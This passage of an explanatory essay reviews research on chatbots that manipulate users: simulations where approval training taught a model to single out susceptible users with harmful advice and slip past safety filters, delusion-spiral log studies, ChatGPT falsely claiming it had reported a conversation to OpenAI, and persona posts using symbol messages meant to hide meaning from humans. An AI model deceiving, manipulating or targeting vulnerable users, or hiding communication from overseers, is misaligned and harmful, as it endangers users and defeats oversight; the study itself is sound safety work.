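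The simulated users who asked for advice about an action hadn't decided whether to take it. One was a transplant patient thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that protected the new organ. If the user went ahead, the simulation made the experience pleasant, which raised the ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users took the harmful step. On political questions, it learned to agree with the user's ideology, however extreme, and told one user who asked about force in politics that violence was necessary.

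| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These numbers measure how pleased the simulated users were, not how much harm the model did. But in these settings harmful replies often pleased them most, and such replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. After training only on advice about actions, it also lied about bookings, and its rating for bookings rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

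### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people who tell a therapist about a drinking problem do not want encouragement to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population of users. The "gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the temptation, while the rest gave high ratings to replies that advised against it. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot keeps in its memory. These profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

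Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behave properly with everyone else. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and wife. Both versions send the same message asking for help. When the profile describes him as open to feedback about his anger, the model praises his honesty and suggests looking for the causes. When it describes him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model tells him his staff are weak and his wife should be more submissive.

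The ratings explain why training favours this split. In the table below, the ratings for good behaviour come from the original model, and the ratings for harmful behaviour come from the model trained only on gameable users. The third row combines the two sets of ratings. The averages are an illustrative calculation for a population with 2% gameable users.

| What the model does | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average |
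|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well with everyone | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.75 |
| Encourages harm with everyone | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.54 |
| Encourages harm only with gameable users | 8.6 | 6.8 | 6.84 |

Harming only gameable users raises the average rating by less than a tenth of a point over good behaviour, a difference a developer watching that average would hardly notice. Training can still teach this, because the gain within a conversation with a gameable user is 4.3 points. In the idealised version of approval training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, the change in how a model answers a message depends only on the rewards for replies to that message, so it doesn't matter how rare the senders are, as long as the model can tell their messages from other people's. In practice rarity matters somewhat, since rare users supply few examples. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on the mixed population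 achieved about half of the possible gain with gameable users, reaching a rating of 6.5, while its rating from other users rose slightly, to 7.1.

### How clear the cues have to be

Reviewers of the paper objected to profiles that call a user gullible, because they make the task easy. Williams and colleagues responded with further tests that used different cues and made half of the users gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that people who liked red were gameable and people who liked blue were not, and it learned this faster than it had with profiles containing the word "gullible". The researchers suspect that the word had made the model more careful at first.

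Other tests gave the model no user profiles. It again learned quickly to tell the two groups apart if their first messages were worded differently enough. When the differences were subtler, it struggled after one message but did better after a second. Even when the first messages were identical, it could learn from the user's next reply, though it made many mistakes. In the two hardest versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

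That error rate would matter much more if gameable users were rare. If 2% of 1,000 users were gameable, the model would encourage harm when talking to 15 of those 20 users and to 196 of the other 980. By the ratings in the table, encouraging harm raises a gameable user's rating by 4.3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5.4, so the average rating would fall and training should discourage the behaviour. Encouraging harm raises the expected rating only when the evidence available to the model makes the user more than about 56% likely to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, reaching that probability takes a cue about 60 times as common among them as among the rest.

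So the 2% result depends on clear cues, and the experiments with subtle cues do not show that a model could find a small minority without clear ones. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have equally clear cues. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model that learns a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to manipulate that user.

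### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues expected two common precautions to help. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In therapy conversations and political questions, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful ones, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. For instance, the model told a truck driver that smoking was a necessity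 in his job.

In booking help, filtering changed the model's deception from inventing reservations to talking users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge often missed replies like this, even though its instructions included a warning that the user couldn't see the errors.

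This change happened across rounds of training. The filter removed one way of getting a good rating, and the training procedure reinforced another that still worked. The result resembles the switch of methods that separates a goal-directed system from one that merely validates, but no single conversation showed the model trying a lie, failing and turning to dissuasion.

### Why standard tests missed it

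The researchers also gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

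| Model | Sycophancy on quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on the tests. The one with added safety data scored better than the original on every test, so a developer relying on them would have thought the precaution had worked, but it was still harmful in therapy conversations. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest that the user is susceptible, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations of the kind the model saw in training, which usually only the developer can do.

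### What the model wrote about its motives

The researchers wanted to see how a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users would explain its advice. They gave it a scratchpad, a space for reasoning that the user does not see, and told it to keep questioning its goals until it reached the root of its motivation. The model had not used a scratchpad during training.

The model's reasoning mostly presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it concluded that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. When the same man's profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the reasoning was sensible. The 2024 version of the paper calls this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Reasoning almost never made the model switch from harmful advice to safe advice. When a profile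 stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, the model advised against it in one of 20 attempts, the only such switch the researchers saw.

A few scratchpads are more alarming. One describes a plan to "further exploit" the user's vulnerabilities, and another describes the aim of building a dependent relationship with a woman who overspent. Read literally, these aims extend beyond the conversation. But therapy talk rewarded a single reply, so the model had never been rewarded for creating dependence. The instructions also called for deeper and deeper motives, which the model may have made up.

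The model's advice sometimes looks more like a response to a learned trigger than a plan to win approval. Gameable users in training gave high ratings only when the model endorsed something they already wanted to do. But the trained model urged methamphetamine on an invented man who had always opposed it, as long as his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, though nothing in training suggested that such a man would be pleased. The favourite-colour test also supports this reading, since a model can associate red with encouragement without any concept of vulnerability.

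### Ratings rather than recruits

These experiments show that approval training alone can make a model single out susceptible users if those users rate harmful responses highly and the model can recognise them. Such a model is more dangerous than one that flatters everybody, because it doesn't target the people most likely to complain. However, it gains only a rating within the conversation.

Advice on actions comes closest to recruitment because the model changed what people did outside the chat. But the action mattered only because it put the user in a good mood for the next rating. A model might need rewards that span many conversations to develop a goal beyond that rating. Williams and colleagues trained on exchanges of up to ten steps, still within one conversation, and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and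 expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The most serious objection is that the researchers put the reward for harm into the simulation. They told the rating model that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted approval for overspending, and training found replies that gave it. The booking tool failed every time, and harmful actions in the advice setting reliably felt good to the user. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and they argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users rate this way. Some plausibly do, because people like validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive and can't see everything a chatbot does. But this doesn't establish how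 many such people there are or how consistently they rate.

The researchers ran no trials with people, citing cost and the ethics of encouraging addiction. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers. That study is evidence that training for approval can teach a model to mislead people, but not that it can teach a model to single out susceptible users, since a model usually has no information about a paid rater.

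The Llama model's small size is a lesser problem. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. All of these models are small compared with the chatbots of 2026. A more capable model might recognise gameable users from subtler cues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

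### Evidence from real feedback since 2025

OpenAI said its GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, had made the model too agreeable in general. It did not report that the model singled out particular users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers used real ratings to improve chatbots already in public use. They built a model to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up, but found it unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. It also learned to recognise the type of conversation, such as romantic role play, instead of the quality of the reply, because some types attract more approval than others. After training on such signals failed, the developers used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.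 This should weaken the pressure towards flattery but not remove it, since the score still affects which replies rank highest.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's replies. This supports the assumption that a minority's ratings can shape a model, though here the damage reached all users, not just those who gave the feedback.

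No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trained on real people's ratings learns to single some of them out, but tests of manipulation have become more realistic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change people's beliefs and behavior. Such a test could still miss a model like the one that targeted 2% of users, unless the participants included people who showed the cues the model had learned to respond to.

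## What do conversation records show about who steers?

Simulations can show that a mechanism works, but researchers need records of real conversations to find out who brought up an idea in a real spiral and who kept it going. Such records are scarce because few people hand over their private chats. They range from complete chat logs from a few people who came to harm to automated ratings of more than a million ordinary conversations.

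### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of 19 users, offers the most detail. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project. The users or their relatives had reported psychological harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o. Because the researchers selected for harm and delusion, the sample can show what happens in spirals but not how common they are.

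There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on each code. A score of 7 or more counted as a match, though some codes, including those about self-harm and violence, required a 9. Members of the team then labelled 20 messages per code without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini matched their majority view 77.9% of the time, but its reliability varied widely between codes.

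The table gives each code's share of the chatbots' messages, averaged across the 19 users. The last column shows how many of the test messages that Gemini flagged were also accepted by the human majority.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Used mystical or metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
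| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed an ability the chatbot lacked | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The figure for claims of feelings or consciousness is well supported, but the 37.5% figure for grand significance is not. People agreed with Gemini on only 4 of 13 messages in that category and often disagreed with one another about what counted, so the true share could be far lower. Moore and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for sycophancy as a whole, with more than 80% of chatbot messages in their introduction and more than 70% in their results.

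The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased something the user had said, extended it and then declared the result important. When one user remarked that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be a bar to sentience, the chatbot offered to explore the thought further and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". This pattern matters most for tracing where an idea came from, but the researchers give no percentage for it. Their code for restating excludes replies that add much to what the user said, and no other code records whether an idea is new to the conversation.

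Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, about twice the rate for users (15.5%). This doesn't show that the chatbots led, because their replies tend to be much longer and so have more room for a delusional claim. A chatbot may also elaborate for pages on a belief that the user stated only once.

The researchers' short summaries of each log give more detail about origins. Some suggest that the delusion began with the user, and others that it began with the chatbot. One user supplied the chatbot with a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Another built on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics and came to believe they had found a way to see into the future. A third asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot offered a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together, so that delusion can't be traced to just one of them.

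One summary comes closer to recruitment. A user who thought the chatbot was conscious showed it articles and accounts from friends that contradicted this. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that he or she was in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Discrediting the user's friends would help a model recruit an ally, but a story of suppression also fits the user's existing belief that the chatbot was being tormented.

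In another log, the user set the goal and the chatbot proposed the next step. The user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he thought the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted to. It is unclear how often chatbots encouraged violence, because Moore and colleagues give 17% in one place and 33.3% in another, and only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages.

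### What keeps a conversation going

If a chatbot were steering people towards longer conversations, some of its messages should predict that the conversation will continue. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (code present) + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation already past) + error.

The coefficient β₁ compares how long conversations continued after messages with and without the code, at the same relative point in a conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

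The equation compares messages from different people, though, without adjusting for who sent them. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot probably talks to it for longer, whatever it says next. Romantic interest was also seldom one-sided. In the three messages after a user expressed it, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot seems to be following the user's lead, but the comparison doesn't show who raised the subject first.

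Moore and colleagues did not set out to detect recruitment. None of their codes covers a chatbot asking the user to do something on its behalf, so the number of such requests in a log would not have affected its score.

### Who starts and who sustains

Mehta and colleagues, working with what appear to be the same users' logs, tested whether a delusional message makes later ones more likely. Their model has the form

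log-odds that a message is delusional = baseline + β(own) · z(own) + β(other) · z(other).

Each z rises when its speaker sends a delusional message, then fades with every turn. The β in front of it measures how strongly that recent history affects the next message. The last column of the table takes into account how often delusional messages occurred.

| Influence | Strength at first (β) | Turns until it halves | Average effect in the logs (log-odds) |
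|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect is nearly gone two turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. When the researchers removed the chatbot's effect on the user from their statistical model, the model fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbot merely echoes someone who would have said the same things anyway. The largest average effect is that of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages. In about a quarter of its messages, this effect raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold.

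This suggests that drift involves more than simple agreement. The simulated sycophant in the second section supported whatever the user had just said, so a moment of doubt from the user was enough to turn it around. A real chatbot continues a transcript that already contains hundreds of its own confident statements. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said it can be difficult for a chatbot in a long conversation to recognise that it has strayed into absurdity and correct course.

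Consistency of this kind can look like a goal, because the chatbot keeps returning to the same claim and resists correction. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off should distinguish the two. The chatbot would no longer have the earlier text to stay consistent with, but a goal it had learned in training would reappear.

The analysis shows only that some kinds of message tend to follow others. If a user's illness was getting worse for other reasons, the user and the chatbot might also both write a run of delusional messages. The labelling model's input included the three messages before each one it labelled, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. The labels describe what the chatbot wrote, so they can't show what, if anything, it was trying to achieve.

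### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

People who donate chat logs to a study of harm have usually had an extreme experience. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time of the study. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks. A larger model rated the rest for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

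Such ratings were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. These figures count conversations rather than people, so the first can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily.

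To see how the distortion arose, the researchers grouped 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe and had a model summarise each group. In the most common pattern, the user looked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Most of the conversations escalated, though Claude seldom made things up. In one group, users went from a suspicion to describing organised stalking by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services, while Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

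In these conversations, the user usually supplied the first idea. But the researchers rated each conversation separately, and a user's suspicion may have come from a conversation the week before. They also found that the summaries did not always match the transcripts. Rating conversations separately is the more serious limit for detecting a purpose in the model's behavior, because a model that prepared a user over several weeks might do nothing a rater would notice in any single conversation.

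The distorted beliefs users adopted are more informative. In one group of about 50 cases, some users believed that dead people were alive and stalking them, while others had beliefs about property fraud, the hidden feelings of someone they loved, aliens, or AI consciousness and corporate abuse. We would expect this variety if chatbots drift into delusion with their users. Only the belief about AI consciousness and corporate abuse looks useful to a chatbot with an agenda. Some of these users sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, but the summary of the cases does not link particular actions to particular beliefs.

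### What users rewarded, and why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them, so Sharma and colleagues could apply the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed.

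Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulations that some users reward harmful replies, and these ratings make that assumption more plausible. A user who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to give the chatbot a low rating, whereas one who regrets a message to an ex-partner can do so. But each rating applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical Claude.

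It is also unclear how far such ratings affect training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit replies that distort the user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the one scored highest by an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This barely changed the proportion of harmful replies. The reward model's scores did not strongly reflect users' preference for such replies, but they did not counteract it either.

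The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before June, which makes the new models an obvious possible cause, but the increase built up over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users also talked more about relationships, health and other personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so the change of topic can't account for all of the increase.

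The people who give ratings may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger part of the sample. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these possibilities and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Allan Brooks and the million-word log

The records discussed so far reduce conversations to labels and summaries, but Steven Adler read all of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery. He gave the log, more than a million words long, to Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher.

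The first elements came from Brooks. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the conversation started with the number pi, and the chatbot's name, Lawrence, came from a running joke of Brooks's. The discovery itself owed more to ChatGPT. According to Is My AI Alive, a small website and a weaker source than the press reports, the chatbot named the theory "Chronoarithmics" and told Brooks that the theory could break standard encryption. The site also reports that he wrote about 90,000 words and received more than a million. The claim about encryption leads easily to the belief Brooks eventually held, that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger and that its fate depended on him.

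An idea can grow this way without anyone planning where it will end. Brooks's curiosity about pi became a theory, the theory acquired a name and an application, and the application implied an emergency. Each step made the one before it seem more important, and Moore and colleagues describe chatbots enlarging users' statements in the same way. The result can't be traced to Brooks alone, since he didn't come to ChatGPT worried about encryption, but it also doesn't show that ChatGPT was heading there from the start.

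Brooks had doubts throughout. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty times that ChatGPT assured him the discovery was real, as he repeatedly asked for confirmation. Moments of doubt should distinguish a sycophant from a persuader, but the wording of these questions makes that harder. Someone who asks "You're not just hyping me up, right?" clearly wants reassurance, which both kinds of chatbot would give.

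Adler also used automated classifiers to measure the flattery in a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025). Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's "uniqueness". These percentages show that the chatbot agreed with nearly everything, but they don't measure how much it added of its own.

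### The report that ChatGPT never made

Brooks got out of the spiral with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. After he turned against ChatGPT, it told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). It then said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation had been marked as a high-severity incident. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) reports that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT cited a moderation flag that did not exist.

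All of this was false. ChatGPT could not report a conversation to OpenAI. Its messages were so insistent that Adler, who knew how the company's systems worked, began to wonder whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

Validation explains both why the chatbot gave up the mathematics it had defended for three weeks and why it lied about a report, since an angry user who wants the company to know what happened will be pleased to hear that it does. The lie could instead have served a hidden purpose. A user who believes the company is already investigating may see less need to complain, which would help a model that wanted to avoid scrutiny. But the chatbot was accusing itself of having reinforced Brooks's delusions, and a model that needed him to believe in his mission would have tried to win him back. The lie also fits a wider pattern,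 since claims to abilities that the chatbot lacked were among the most frequent codes in the 19 users' logs, although people confirmed only 5 of the 14 that Gemini had flagged in the test.

The log can't settle the matter because it records ChatGPT's behavior in only one set of circumstances. A researcher with access to the same model could replay the conversation up to that point and change what Brooks says he wants. If he asked to keep the episode private, a model that validates users would promise to do so. A model steering him away from a complaint would keep doing so even after he said he was about to file one.

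Brooks complained to OpenAI several times. Adler found that support staff mostly sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. He also argues that OpenAI had classifiers that could have detected the excessive validation, but had not connected them to anything that would act on it. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

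### The Lines lawsuit

ChatGPT backed down when Brooks challenged it, but a lawsuit against OpenAI describes a case in which it did not. Michael Lines, who sued in July 2026, alleges that over several weeks he came to believe that he was Jesus, then that ChatGPT was God, and finally that he should end his life to "come home" to it (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026). The logs show that ChatGPT persisted even when he told it he was worried about being delusional.

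Lines survived a suicide attempt and logged back in to ChatGPT a few days after waking up in hospital. According to his complaint, it then tried to "coax him back to that dark place". When he wrote that his "attempt to go offline failed miserably", it replied that he was still very much online and asked if he wanted a "full systems sweep" or to "go dark for real this time".

If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot drew a recovering user back towards the delusion after he expressed doubt. Simple agreement with his latest message would not explain that, but the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies might, in the way Mehta and colleagues describe. The exchange after the hospital also has another possible explanation. Lines had described his suicide attempt in computer terms, and the reply continued the metaphor, offering one option that sounds like a repair and another that sounds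 like an invitation to die. A chatbot that did not understand what "offline" meant could have written both.

The reply is just as dangerous under either reading, but recruitment explains it poorly, because a model that wanted Lines to act on its behalf would have needed him alive. The complaint also quotes passages that support its legal claim, and no court has yet tested them. They can show that ChatGPT wrote certain words, but the claim that it "tried" to bring him back is the complaint's interpretation.

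### The same user with a different chatbot

It is impossible to tell from a log how another model would have answered Brooks or Lines. Researchers can approximate that comparison by having a language model play the user in conversations with several chatbots. Tim Hua ran an early test like this in August 2025 and found that models treated the same simulated user differently. Researchers in London ran a test, described by McGill University, that put each of eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns. Half of the scenarios contained open delusions and half only hinted at them, and some models again protected the user better than others.

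In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, more closely. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, grandiose or psychotic ideas, and home-made science. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, then played the user for 20 turns. Earlier tests had reached the chatbots through the programming interface for software developers. In this study, research assistants also copied each message by hand into the ChatGPT website that ordinary users see. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

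On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the protective behaviours. It still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. The two assistants' grades agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for the overall scores), but the main results were the same whichever assistant's grades Kirgis and colleagues used.

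A model's name did not reliably predict its behaviour. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the programming interface as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers retested one of the programming interfaces two months later, its behaviour had reversed completely. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

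The comparison shows that spirals don't depend on the user alone. Every chatbot received the same opening messages, so the differences must come mainly from the models and from the instructions and filters that companies add. The conversations then diverged because Kimi K2 responded to whatever the chatbot wrote. This divergence is part of what the test measures, since a chatbot that encourages a delusion gets a more deluded user on the next turn.

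Drift would also predict GPT-5's lower score on the website. OpenAI had promised to reduce sycophancy after the failed update of April 2025, and its next major model reinforced delusions less. But the graders would probably have missed a model that had switched from flattery to other methods, because the eight behaviours they looked for don't include requests made on the chatbot's own behalf. To test for recruitment, researchers would need a simulated user who refuses such a request.

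## Did the chatbot personas of 2025 recruit their users?

In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write. She surveyed the public posts of people who were already speaking for a chatbot. Such posts can show what users did after talking to a chatbot, which chat logs seldom record. She reports that chatbot personas were "convincing their users to do things which promote certain interests". Nobody has published a fuller case for recruitment, and a later post, *Persona Parasitology*, calls hers the definitive account.

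### How Lopez searched

Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and looked at a few other websites, all by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search. But most of the people she found did not seem psychotic. They were posting on behalf of chatbot characters she named Spiral Personas, which wrote constantly about spirals and recursion.

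In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases, including people with no delusions, and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. One reader replied that most people write almost nothing online, so a million users could be affected without anyone noticing. Lopez's guess makes sense only if the personas are good at getting their users to post, which is one of the things the survey was meant to find out.

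The users had some traits in common, including heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Without figures for other Reddit users, we can't tell from these traits who is at risk. Lopez published no table of cases, although a commenter asked for an anonymized one with dates, forums and features that others could check. When another commenter objected to her statement that most cases were "clearly parasitic", she changed it to say that they seemed so to her.

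### From awakening to joint posts

Lopez describes a typical sequence and assigns each stage a month, though the timing varied a lot and she chose the order partly to tell the story. In April 2025, someone with an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes a long-dormant one, reports having "awakened" ChatGPT. In May, the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience, with a few lines of their own and a long manifesto in the persona's voice. The user stops posting about their earlier interests, and the chatbot soon writes most of the account's comments. The pair call themselves a "dyad" and sign their posts together. Many describe the relationship as a romance.

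By July, some accounts contained almost nothing that a person seemed to have written. Two personas would hold long exchanges while their users copied the messages back and forth. At least one user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update that Lopez wrote in March 2026.

Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, but many users later moved their persona to Gemini, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. Lopez thinks the chatbot often suggested the move. She concludes that the persona is the agent and the model only runs it. This complicates the idea that recruitment is influence that serves a model's own goal. If a page of text transfers a goal from GPT-4o to Claude, the goal belongs to the character the text describes, and each model pursues it only while playing that character.

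### What the users made

In June, in the typical sequence, the user starts a project. Lopez found several kinds, which often overlapped.

| Project | What the user did | What would outlast the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Posted short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in another person's chat | New personas |
| Spores | Saved a description of one persona, to restore it later or in another model | That persona |
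| Communities and websites | Opened a Reddit forum, a Discord server or a personal site | An audience for the personas' writing |
| Manifestos | Published long texts about spirals, recursion and consciousness | Text on which developers may train later models |
| AI-rights advocacy | Campaigned for legal and moral protection of AI | Better treatment of AI systems |

Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind. She considers most seeds harmless. Users generally kept spores to themselves, though they shared guides to making them. The websites and manifestos promoted what she calls Spiralism, a loose quasi-religion in which "the Spiral" stands for AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Many manifestos were openly intended to get Spiralism into the training data of future models. The people who posted them were more modest than the typical author of a theory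 of everything, and often said they knew little about the subject.

Different personas made similar demands for AI rights. A typical "AI Bill of Rights" that CivAI quotes includes existence, autonomy, memory, refusal and legal protection. The most important demand was for continuity between chats, and the personas called the lack of it "the Ache". This advocacy worries Lopez least, because it was mostly honest and usually matched something the user already valued. But if a persona did have a goal of its own, even an open request to campaign for its rights would be a clear case of recruiting.

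### Messages that users could not read

Some posts consisted largely of emoji and alchemical symbols, nearly always with the stated purpose of letting AIs communicate without humans understanding. Lopez gave one of these messages to several models, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT, Gemini and a small Claude model found similar themes in it, such as freedom of thought and release from restrictions. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination, and a larger Claude model denied that it meant anything. Lopez concluded that the message conveyed some meaning, though not much. The ordinary associations of the symbols could account for most of that meaning. For example, a chain next to a red cross suggests freedom. She did not repeat the test with a random string of symbols, a comparison that would have shown how much the models were making up.

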